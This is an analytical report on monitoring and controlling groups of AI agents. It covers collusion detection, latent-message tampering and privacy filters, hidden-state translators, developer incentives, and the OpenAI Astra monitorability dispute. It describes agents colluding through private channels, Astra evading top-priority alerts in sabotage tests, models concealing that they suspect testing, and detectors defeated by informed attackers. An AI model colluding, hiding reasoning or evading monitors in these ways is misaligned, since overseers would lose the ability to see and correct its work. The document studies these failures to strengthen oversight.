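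Mohsin and Rahman present the 5% figure as an upper limit for monitors that read agents' public positions, but not for text monitors in general, since three others in the table did better. All of these monitors had little evidence to read, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. Most of those attempts failed. In 81% of the successful attempts, at least one colluder had argued for it. Arguing for an option does not prove collusion, but the pattern shows that colluders usually had to say something publicly to get their way.

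These results are also a poor measure of what text could reveal through a hub. The colluders made their plans in a private channel that the text monitors could not read. A hub that carried every message would have logged those plans. The monitors therefore failed mostly because they did not see every message, which is a good argument for combining plain language with central routing. But agents that knew a hub monitored every message might write more carefully, so the private messages in this experiment do not show how much a hub would catch.

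The evidence is less clear for collusion that nobody instructed. Rose and colleagues used a setting in which two agents accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug prevents them from sending enough of the work to check. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. Agents stated that they were colluding in only 2 of those rounds, and the best probe method reached an AUROC of 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman analysed released examples of the same kind of collusion and found that it was easier to detect from text. The agents discussed the collusion openly, so a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89, while the researchers' probe did no better than chance.

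The difference may arise because Rose and colleagues searched the agents' justifications and later reflections, while Mohsin and Rahman looked at the channel between the agents. Rose and colleagues also caution that some of their agents may have judged badly rather than colluded. Overseers should probably treat agents' messages to each other and their later explanations as separate evidence.

*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports better results in simulated auctions with a monitor that combines hidden states with agents' influence on one another's actions. The monitor's AUROC was 0.993 when all the agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they did not. These figures pool collusion through text with collusion through latent messages, so they do not show how well the monitor detects each kind separately.

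### Coordination that no single record shows

Agents can coordinate without any one of them behaving unusually. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and each one's choices look like coin flips, but the two never choose the same side. Either record alone seems random. Together they show a perfect relationship, which information theory measures as

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit

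*H* is the uncertainty in a set of choices. Each agent's choice has one bit of uncertainty, and the two choices together also have only one bit, because knowing one reveals the other.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses information theory to test for coordination among agents. A test based on behaviour can work even if the messages are unreadable or missing, but it needs many observations, and it detects helpful teamwork as well as harmful collusion. An overseer could use the test to decide which messages to read, but would still need to read them to learn what the agents were coordinating on.

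### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

After something goes wrong, an overseer needs to know which agent made the decisive error, and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call this failure attribution and note that it can take people considerable effort. They tested three ways for a language model to do it. The model can read the whole log at once and name the agent and step, go through the log one step at a time until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly narrow the log to the half it judges to contain the error until one step remains.

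Each method of finding the decisive error in a log has a weakness that gets worse as the log grows. Reading the whole log at once can overload the model. Checking one step at a time gives the model many chances to stop too early. If the decisive error is at step 50 and the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it has a 92% chance of stopping before it reaches the error (1 − 0.95⁴⁹). The halving method needs seven decisions for a log of 100 steps, but if each is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

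Later work has looked for more efficient methods. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), for example, uses a compact representation of agents' reasoning. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* still lists failure attribution and collusion detection among the research areas the foundation wants to fund. It also warns that oversight designed for individual agents may not scale to large groups.

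Plain-language messages help overseers trace failures because the error is often in what one agent told another. If a tester wrongly reports that a disk is healthy and the release agent then ships the software, an overseer who sees only their actions would suspect the release agent. An overseer who also reads the message can see that the tester gave it false information. Some failures have no single culprit, though, because they may require both a vague instruction and a careless reading of it.

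### False alarms and reading in time

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts if harmful messages are rare. Suppose a group sends 70,000 messages, roughly the volume in the Hugging Face case, and 1% are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 630 of the 700 harmful messages and 3,465 of the 69,300 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

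In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of messages that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps detection at 90%.

| Harmful messages | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 630 | 3,465 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 630 | 693 | 48% |
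| 1% | 0.1% | 630 | 69 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63 | 3,497 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63 | 70 | 47% |

When harmful messages are rare, reducing false alarms matters much more than improving detection. If 1% of messages are harmful, a monitor that catches all of them but also flags 5% of harmless messages would be right in only 17% of its alerts. The g-mean² score doesn't reflect this because it gives equal weight to accuracy on harmful and harmless messages. A monitor with 90% detection and 5% false alarms scores 0.855, and so does one with 95% detection and 10% false alarms, but the second would produce twice as many false alerts (6,930 instead of 3,465 in 70,000 messages).

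The false-alarm rate can also change when the agents' task changes. Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold of their strongest probe to allow 1% false alarms on one of two tasks, then used it on the other. The rate rose to 2.5% or 4.0%, depending on which task they had used to set the threshold. In the example with 70,000 messages, an increase from 1% to 4% would add about 2,100 false alerts. Developers can correct the threshold using ordinary messages from the new task, without examples of collusion.

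Someone has to review the alerts. If the 4,095 alerts in the first example arrived evenly over five days, there would be about 34 an hour. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each could handle 30 an hour, so one person working day and night would fall behind. OpenAI's monitoring system ranks alerts by priority, and those at the highest level page its security team, who can stop the agents' work. But in the sabotage tests, Astra sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alert, so people may not see a problem quickly even when the monitor detects it.

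Software can act sooner by blocking messages automatically. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of agent groups, includes a monitor that sends each message and tool call to a small language model, which gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. By default, the system blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. The model receives only one item at a time and has no memory, so it would miss messages that are harmful only in combination. With the error rates in the first example, automatic blocking would also stop 3,465 legitimate messages.

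Grouping alerts by agent makes them much more informative. If 1,200 agents sent the 70,000 messages, each would send about 58. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest agent would trigger about three alerts, while an agent whose messages were half harmful would trigger about 28. If false alarms were independent, fewer than one honest agent in a thousand would reach ten alerts, so an overseer could start with the agents above that number. But an honest agent that uses unusual jargon may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. An agent that sends only one or two harmful messages would stay below the threshold, so the most serious individual alerts still need a separate review.

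## Inspecting and protecting hidden-state messages

A monitor that reads text is no use when agents exchange caches or hidden states, but overseers can still store these latent messages, test whether they change what the receiver does, confirm who sent them and restrict what they may contain. Probes and translation tools can also recover some of their meaning. But a plain-language rule is meant to let overseers see what one agent is telling another, and no current tool reliably shows this for latent messages.

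*Vision Wormhole* (2026) divides research on securing latent channels into auditing their contents, protecting their integrity and controlling what they disclose. Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others. For example, a cache can arrive exactly as the sender produced it and reveal no private data, yet still contain a harmful plan.

### A readable message beside an unreadable one

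Developers could have each agent send a short readable message along with its cache. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero tested this arrangement on HiddenBench, a set of 65 questions for groups whose members each know only some of the facts. A planner noted what evidence the question required. Each specialist received the shared facts and some private ones, then wrote a short message. It sent the message and its full KV cache, which included five steps of unwritten reasoning, to a coordinator that gave the final answer. In the text version, the coordinator received only the messages.

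They also used HotPotQA, a larger set of questions that require facts from several documents. The table shows how often the coordinator's answer exactly matched the correct one.

| Test | Model | Short messages only | Full caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench (65 questions) | Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| HiddenBench (65 questions) | Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 41.5% |
| HotPotQA (7,405 questions) | Qwen3-4B | 24.4% | 45.0% |
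| HotPotQA (7,405 questions) | Qwen3-8B | 37.8% | 52.8% |

In the first row, the agents answered 15 questions correctly with text and 22 with caches, a difference that could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to +23.1 points). The HotPotQA results are much stronger evidence of a gain. But the text agents were at a disadvantage because a cache, unlike a short message, covers everything a specialist has read. A single Qwen3-4B model that received all the HiddenBench facts as text answered 18 questions correctly, so longer messages that quoted the facts might have narrowed the gap.

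The caches carried information that the coordinator used. For 10 of 21 questions that a group had answered correctly, leaving out one particular specialist made the answer wrong. Overseers could run the same test on a stored log they can't read. The caches averaged about 72 megabytes per specialist, so 70,000 of them, the number of messages in the Hugging Face case, would take about 5 terabytes. That is affordable to store, but rerunning the receiver for every message would be expensive.

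Cheng and colleagues show why such tests should also include a scrambled message. They encoded one model's decision as 16 artificial embeddings and gave them to a second model that checked answers. Over 200 questions, the checker ruined 36 more answers than it fixed. With scrambled embeddings the figure was 46, so the damage came mostly from the disruption rather than the message's meaning.

### What the visible message does not reveal

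Brito and Baquero then altered the hidden state of one specialist per question while its visible message still looked normal. Two kinds of alteration reduced the group's correct answers from 21 to zero. A third had almost no effect, so the coordinator could tolerate some alterations.

A verifier that read the visible messages could exclude specialists it distrusted. In the two damaging cases, it raised the number of correct answers from zero to only 10 and 9, because it checked the text rather than the hidden states. It also did little better than chance when specialists lied in their text, excluding 33 of 65 liars and 89 of 188 honest specialists.

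A group that settles on an attacker's chosen answer may look normal, unlike one that gives useless answers. When one specialist had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, the group gave that answer to 27 of the 65 questions. In a closer study of 16 questions, Brito and Baquero traced some of this steering to the specialist's cache.

A plain-language rule therefore has to exclude such caches even when a readable message comes with them.

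### Checks on the cache itself

The simplest check in *When Latent Agents Lie* looks for a specialist whose cache contains much larger numbers than its peers' caches. It caught every case of the two damaging alterations and flagged none of the 253 honest caches. But it caught none of the attacks designed to avoid it, the worst of which left the group with 5 correct answers. That attack required access to the coordinator's model, and versions made without it did far less damage.

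A trained detector did no better against an attacker who knew about it. It excluded none of the 65 corrupted specialists, and the group got 6 answers right, compared with 7 when the system excluded a specialist at random. Any tool that searches hidden states for signs of trouble can seem to work well until somebody tries to evade it.

Brito and Baquero had more success with a check on where a cache comes from. The system attaches a code to each cache:

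tag = HMAC(*k*; sender, session, model, visible message, cache format, cache contents)

HMAC is a standard method of computing a short code from data and a secret key. If anyone without the key changes the cache, moves it to another session or pairs it with a different message, the code no longer matches. In replays of earlier runs, checking the code led to all 774 unaltered caches being accepted and all 295 altered ones being rejected. The replays used stored descriptions of the caches because the full contents were no longer available. Separate small tests showed that the check also detects a change to a single number in a cache.

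After rejecting a cache, the system can drop it or replace it with the specialist's visible message. On HiddenBench, dropping it gave 22 correct answers and replacing it gave 12. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two policies were about equal, with 45 and 46 correct answers.

A hub is well placed to do this check because it can verify each code before delivering the cache. *KVMARK* addresses the same problem with a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern that breaks if someone alters the cache. Both methods protect honest agents' messages from tampering in transit, but they don't help if the sender is dishonest, because its harmful cache will carry a valid code.

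### Limiting what a cache gives away

A cache can also reveal sensitive information. An agent that has read a customer's medical record may pass on traces of it in the cache, even if its written output never mentions the record. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that removes such traces before the agent sends the cache.

The filter learns by competing with an adversary. Suppose an agent has a private input *s* and computes keys *K* and values *V*. It sends

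*m* = *g*(*K*, *V*)

where *g* is the filter. The adversary is a separate network that sees the messages and tries to reconstruct *s*. Its reconstruction loss is

*L*(rec) = E[−log p(*s* | *m*)]

which is low when the adversary assigns a high probability to the true private input. Training alternates between two steps:

- With the filter fixed, the adversary practises for several rounds to make *L*(rec) as low as possible.
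- With the adversary fixed, the filter changes to reduce *L*(task) − *β* *L*(rec), where *L*(task) measures how badly the group does its work and *β* sets the weight on privacy.

The filter therefore keeps what the receivers need and removes what helps the adversary. Asif and colleagues trained one version against an adversary that sees a single link and another against an adversary that sees every message in the system. The table shows their results for a chain of four agents running Qwen3-4B on PrivacyLens, a privacy test.

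| Protection | Successful reconstructions | Task accuracy | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 72.0% | 0.78 |
| Privacy rules for agents' outputs | 84.5% | 70.0% | 0.61 |
| Random noise added to caches | 33.2% | 42.0% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard, trained on single links | 25.9% | 67.1% | 0.65 |
| LCGuard, trained on the whole system | 21.6% | 71.0% | 0.71 |

Rules about what agents write barely helped, because the data leaked through the caches. Across two tests and two network shapes with this model, the whole-system version of LCGuard reduced the rate of successful reconstructions from 87–89% to 22–26% and lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The results for Llama-3.1-8B deserve less weight. For all five methods, its reconstruction and helpfulness figures are identical to three decimal places on both tests, which is very unlikely for separate measurements.

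About a fifth of reconstructions still succeeded, and a better adversary would succeed more often. In a separate series of runs, the success rate rose from 28.5% with a small adversary to 36.5% with a larger one. Putting more weight on privacy by raising *β* from 0.25 to 2 reduced successful reconstructions from 32.0% to 19.5%, but also lowered task accuracy from 73.0% to 61.0%.

LCGuard protects privacy but is not designed to reveal what agents intend. It could make oversight harder, because an overseer who tries to recover information from a cache does much the same thing as the adversary. A developer could store the unfiltered cache in a secure log for the overseer, but that log would contain the private data.

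The 87% figure is also mildly encouraging for oversight, because a trained network could recover a good deal of an agent's private input from an unprotected cache. But that input is what the agent has read, which may not reveal what it plans to do. If two agents had read the same company accounts, one to audit them and the other to plan a fraud, their private input would be the same.

### From probes to translations

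Probes can be used to look for intent, but each one detects only what it has learned to detect. In the collusion experiments, the strongest probe had mostly learned to recognise secret instructions, not the decision to follow them. *LatentQA* trains a language model on pairs of hidden states and questions about them. An overseer can then ask open-ended questions and get answers in sentences, rather than a probe's single score or word, but still has to think of the right question.

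The Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, converts a hidden state into a list of words for the concepts it represents, without needing a question. It does this using the average effect of small changes in the state. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably and discards groups of hidden states that give poor readings. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the lens reveals concepts that a model could put into words rather than its more automatic processing. A harmful automatic habit might therefore not appear on the list.

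A natural language autoencoder goes further and produces a written description. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, it consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns a hidden state *h* into text, and the other turns the text back into a hidden state *ĥ*:

*h* → description → *ĥ*

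Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains why the method reconstructs the hidden state from its description. Nobody knows what a hidden state means, so researchers have no correct translation to compare the description with. But they can measure how close *ĥ* is to *h*, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed such findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the descriptions than without them.

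The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. Two models that learn together could in principle develop a private code, as negotiating chatbots have done, and a description could then support a good reconstruction while misleading a human reader. The descriptions read as plausible, though, and they became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. The method translates hidden states inside a single model, whereas a cache passed between agents contains keys and values from every layer, so extending the method to caches would need separate tests.

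By December, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported a similar move away from full explanation in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Overseers are therefore unlikely to get a complete account of what a latent message contains any time soon.

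The need for these tools is growing even where agents write in plain language. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### What a translator would have to achieve

Liu recommends using text where people need to oversee the work, and latent messages for intermediate exchanges that users do not need to see. But if agents were planning something harmful, they would do it in those exchanges. A developer could safely make the exchanges latent only if a translator revealed such plans at least as well as text does.

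That standard is higher than it seems, because overseers can also use a translator under a plain-language rule. Suppose a text monitor and a translator each miss 20% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, an overseer who uses both misses 4%. Without the text, the translator would have to miss only 4% on its own to do as well. If both tend to miss the same plans, the text adds less and the standard is lower.

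The translation would also have to be complete. Developers could test this by rebuilding the latent message from its translation, giving it to the receiver and checking whether the receiver behaves as before. Any difference would show that the translation had left out something the receiver used. The test would have to cover harmful behaviour as well as accuracy, since a single missing instruction might not affect ordinary tasks.

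A translator that passed this test would weaken the case for latent messages, because if the words contain everything the receiver needs, the agents could send the words instead. Latent messages would still be faster, but the system would lose much of that speed if it had to translate each message before delivering it. Translating messages afterwards, or translating only a sample, would preserve the speed but leave the overseer unable to stop most harmful messages in time.

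A developer needs many tests with known harmful messages to show that a translator rarely misses them. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of catching all *n* test messages is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 tests without a miss, or 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. These figures apply only to harmful messages like the ones tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

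Some of the tests would need agents trying to evade the translator, because the detectors in *When Latent Agents Lie* did badly against informed attackers. Evasion may not require an attacker. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that training data describing monitors of models' written reasoning led models to evade them. Developers should therefore keep some translators out of training and use them only for testing. They would also have to repeat the tests for each new model, particularly when the translator starts as a copy of the model it reads and may share that model's blind spots.

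Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that no defence based on a model's words, or on concepts read from its hidden states, can be completely sound, because the model computes with numbers and any translation into language loses something. He recommends adding protections that do not depend on understanding the model. One is taint tracking, in which the system labels all data that a model has influenced and keeps it away from specified parts of the computer. This could stop an agent from changing its own permissions, whether the idea reached it in English or in a cache.

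## Whether developers will keep the restrictions

Central routing, plain-language messages and their supporting checks all place some burden on developers. A developer that drops them may gain an advantage over its rivals, while everyone shares the added risk.

### An illustrative game

Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep or drop a restriction such as the plain-language rule. The numbers here are made up to illustrate the incentive. A developer that drops the restriction gains 3 at its rival's expense, for instance by winning customers with faster agents. It also causes expected harm of 1 to each developer, because agents that nobody can follow are more likely to cause an accident that damages the whole industry. The table shows developer A's total first and developer B's second.

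| | B keeps the restriction | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the restriction | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A drops it | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps the restriction, A gets 2 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets −2 by dropping it and −4 by keeping it. A is therefore better off by 2 if it drops the restriction, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop the restriction and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept it.

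An expected penalty above 2 reverses the choice. If an inspector catches a violation with probability *d* and imposes a fine *F*, the expected penalty is *dF*. The fine has to exceed 4 if the inspector catches half of all violations, and 40 if the inspector catches one in 20. Wrongful fines weaken the incentive, because a developer that may have to pay anyway has less reason to comply. If *f* is the probability of fining a developer that kept the restriction, the condition becomes

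(*d* − *f*)*F* > 2

With *d* at 50% and *f* at 10%, the fine has to exceed 5.

Two developers might also keep the restriction without a regulator if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps it until it discovers that the other has dropped it, then drops it for good. Let *q* be the chance of discovering a violation after each round, and *δ* the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with the current one. Dropping the restriction then does not pay if

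*q* > (1 − *δ*)/*δ*

A developer with *δ* = 0.9 keeps the restriction if the chance of discovery is above 11%. With *δ* = 0.6, the chance must be above 67%, and with *δ* below 0.5, the developer drops the restriction even if discovery is certain. A company that expects the next few months to decide who leads in AI gives little weight to later rounds, so its *δ* is low and a rival's threat to retaliate may not deter it.

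The outcome also depends on the assumed gain of 3. If a developer gained less than 1 by dropping the restriction, the expected harm to itself would outweigh the gain and there would be no dilemma.

### Commercial reasons to keep or drop text

Latent messages have made some groups of small models about four times as fast as text did, but a system speeds up only to the extent that its agents spend time writing. If writing takes a share *s* of the running time and a new method makes it *k* times faster, the whole system becomes

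1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. With *k* = 4, agents that spend 80% of their time writing would finish 2.5 times as fast. Agents that spend 20% of their time writing, and the rest running tests or waiting for websites, would be only 1.18 times as fast.

Developers may also drop text to save money. Scribner cites results in which agents using latent messages generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens. The drop in tokens probably overstates the saving, because latent steps and large caches also use computing power. Developers have the same incentive with a model's private reasoning. Eadicicco (2026), in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, reports that having a model write out its chain of thought is slower and more expensive than letting it work internally.

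Readable messages also save developers money. When a job fails, a programmer can read what one agent told the next without building a tool to interpret a cache. A bank or hospital that has to explain a decision to an auditor can produce the messages that led to it. Text also lets a company combine models from different vendors. Commercial services normally accept and return text and keep their models' hidden states private, so a customer could not use those states to connect two vendors' models even if it could translate between them.

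Like a penalty, these benefits reduce the incentive to drop the restriction. In the illustrative game, both developers would keep the plain-language rule without a regulator if readable messages were worth more than 2 to each.

The reasons to keep plain-language messages matter least inside the companies that build the models. A developer can run thousands of agents on one model, with full access to its hidden states and no customer asking to see the messages. Its engineers still need to debug the system, but they can build special tools for that. Outsiders would also have little chance of discovering that the agents had stopped using plain language. Plain language is therefore most likely to last in products that connect different vendors' models and least likely in a developer's own research, where agents may be doing the work that most needs oversight.

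Companies may also adopt a technology before anyone has shown that it is worth the risk. *What is neuralese?* remarks that technology companies are often keen to develop things with large downsides and dubious benefits. The remark is more a jibe than evidence, but it points to a weakness in the game, which assumes that developers know their gains and losses. A company that overestimates the advantage of latent messages could drop text even if that leaves it worse off.

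### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

The clearest public test of these incentives so far concerns reasoning inside a single model, not messages between agents. On September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information cited an unnamed person who knew about the model's development in reporting that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth.

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of the layers repeatedly before choosing the next token. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once. As Hashim explains, this lets a developer get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. But the model can also do more of its thinking before it writes anything, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

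Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was also alarmed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could not do much in a single step. If Astra can do at most about twice as much in one step, it probably still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Fortune (2026) reports that he and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited its use of the technique.

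This did not satisfy all the critics. Some wanted companies to follow a norm against ever giving up monitorability for performance, under which even a small step is serious. Another concern is that developers may be able to increase the number of loops later under pressure from a competitor. At least one research model has run with 64 loops, but more loops do not always improve results, so it is unclear how far a company could take this.

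Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was more sceptical of the alarm. He pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a chain of thought, and that making a model larger can also reduce how much it has to write. If he is right, a ban on looped models would miss much of the problem. A limit on how much computation a model can do between written tokens would cover both looped and very deep models, although developers would have to agree on how to measure that computation.

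OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and says that keeping chains of thought monitorable is a core research goal. In the system card, OpenAI adds that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI gives no figure for this limit, so it is hard for anyone outside the company to tell whether it has kept the promise.

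OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls a significant computing cost, and paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. This is evidence against the simplest reading of the game, because a leading developer paid for more oversight while competing with others. But OpenAI had more reason to do so by then, because the harm was already visible. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it had rated Astra's hacking ability as critical, the level at which its own policy requires safeguards even for internal use.

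Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's tests show the company can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. His reasons are that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and more capable without writing it out, and that their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. He does not mention Astra's architecture as a reason.

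OpenAI tries not to grade its models' chains of thought, but it has to supervise many of the messages they send. The more agents in a group reason through their messages, the harder it is to supervise the messages without also grading the reasoning. A plain-language rule would keep the messages in words, but the models would still be under pressure to make them look acceptable.

In October, CNN asked OpenAI why Astra was harder to monitor and whether the company planned to make future models easier to monitor. According to Eadicicco, OpenAI referred to what it had already published. Earlier that month, the company had said it was investing "significant resources" in monitoring its models.

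Astra's loops run inside one model, and agents using it are still limited to sending each other text. The dispute is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has dropped plain language between agents. It does support one part of the game, since outsiders learned about the change from a leak, which is an unreliable way to detect violations. But the game only lets each developer keep a restriction or drop it, and Astra became harder to monitor partly through general progress, which did not require anyone to set out to reduce oversight.

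### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* illustrates this incentive with a scenario in which a fictional company leading the race to build advanced AI adopts neuralese in 2027 because it makes the company's models much more capable. Scribner notes that the scenario treats this as a turning point at which people lose the ability to oversee AI.

The scenario is a forecast, and its detail does not make it more likely to be right. It shows one way competition could lead a developer to give up readable reasoning, but this depends on the assumption that neuralese provides a large advantage. Recurrent depth is only a small step towards the scenario's version of neuralese, which also includes a numerical memory that agents share. By December 2026, no company was publicly known to have built a frontier system of this kind, so events had neither confirmed nor ruled out the forecast.

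### From orchestrators to direct messages

Outsiders can track network shape in public products more easily than message language. When Anthropic described its Research system in June 2025, its engineers noted that the subagents could not coordinate with one another and that one slow subagent could hold up the whole system. In February 2026 the company added agent teams to Claude Code as an experimental feature that users had to switch on. Agents in a team can message each other directly.

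This is a move towards direct messaging, but it keeps the orchestrator. Agent teams still have a lead agent that coordinates the work, and ordinary subagents still report to the agent that called them. One company's products are also weak evidence of an industry-wide trend.

Other products are making communication more centralised. Google Cloud's gateway, for example, gives companies one place to check and log the traffic between their agents. The two developments are compatible, because agents can choose whom to message while a program carries the messages. In Claude Code's agent teams, the product's software delivers each message, so it could also record the message or check it before delivering it.

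Developers have much less reason to drop a routing program than an orchestrator. A routing program adds only milliseconds to each message, whereas an orchestrator can become a bottleneck. In small groups, central and direct arrangements perform about equally well, and customers want logs for their own purposes. In the game, the gain from bypassing a routing program may well be below 1, in which case developers would keep the program even if there were no penalty for bypassing it.

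This could change in large groups of agents if the routing program had to run a slow check on every message. A developer might then keep the log but give up the ability to stop messages before they arrive. A diagram of the system would still show central routing, so a rule that requires central routing needs to specify what the routing program must do.

### Company commitments

Much of the public commitment to readable AI concerns what a model writes to itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Its authors included Pachocki and other staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) recommended that developers measure monitorability and use the results when deciding how to train and deploy models.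 The threats he listed included a shift to latent reasoning, training pressures and drift away from legible English.

The paper did not bind the authors' employers, but it may have made giving up readable reasoning more damaging to their reputations. When the report about Astra appeared, OpenAI defended the model as still monitorable, which suggests that the norm of keeping reasoning readable had some force. The norm did not prevent monitorability from declining 14 months after the paper.

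Such norms also depend on people inside the companies who are willing to argue for them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all co-written the paper while working elsewhere. OpenAI said the dismissals were not tied to employees voicing safety concerns, Eadicicco reports. According to the Associated Press, the company accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, an accusation they dispute.

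Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to train Claude models in how to act and why, covers messages between agents. Under it, Claude should consider whether the people it works for would approve of a message if they fully understood it. A message meant to evade human oversight fails this test, and Claude should neither follow it nor pass it on. This guides the model's conduct but does not restrict how Anthropic connects its agents. Developers can learn whether Claude follows the guidance in practice only by testing it and reading what it sends.

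Microsoft's draft code of conduct is more specific about language and bans neuralese. Baronchelli quotes its rationale: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it". *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is 37 pages long and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Microsoft could still change it. The broad definition of neuralese is another difficulty. Inspectors can look for software that passes caches between agents, but they would have to judge case by case whether a group's shorthand had become unintelligible.

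TechRadar describes a paper in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West warn of "interactional opacity", where a group of AI systems behaves coherently but becomes increasingly hard for people to interpret. They encourage the wider industry to use communication methods that people can still understand, but developers are free to ignore this recommendation.

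### Government agreements and proposed rules

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps do not prescribe how agents should communicate, but the auditors could ask how a company's agents are connected and whether anyone can read their messages. The standards could require companies to answer.

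In December 2026 Microsoft proposed legal requirements for AI in *AI Safety Can't Wait*. Governments would have to test the most advanced models before release. Each agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. High-risk systems would also need an externally controlled brake that could pause, isolate or shut down unauthorised activity. The proposals would not require a hub. According to Baronchelli, the report also argues that developers should not be allowed to give advanced agents more autonomy in research until they can monitor them. This would apply to the internal work where plain language is most at risk.

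Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, justifies these proposals with an argument much like the one in the game. He says the technology sector has created a system "that no one within it controls" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). On this view, no company can solve the problem alone, so the law has to restrain all of them.

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses the company of double standards and suggests that the rules would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. A company can sincerely ask for a rule that it does not yet follow, because in the game each developer would rather both be bound by a rule than both drop the restriction. But the concern about smaller rivals is reasonable, because audits and secure logs have fixed costs that a large company can afford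 more easily. Lawmakers could address this by making the requirements depend on a system's capability and the number of agents it runs.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wants governments or industry to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into widely mandated standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until such standards exist. His proposal covers safety in general and does not set a rule for messages between agents.

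Chris Painter, a researcher who investigates these systems and helps lead METR, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. Eadicicco reports that he told CNN in an interview that investigators would find "just numbers everywhere" if models stopped using readable language. Testimony can influence legislation, but it doesn't require developers to do anything, so there is no compliance to check.

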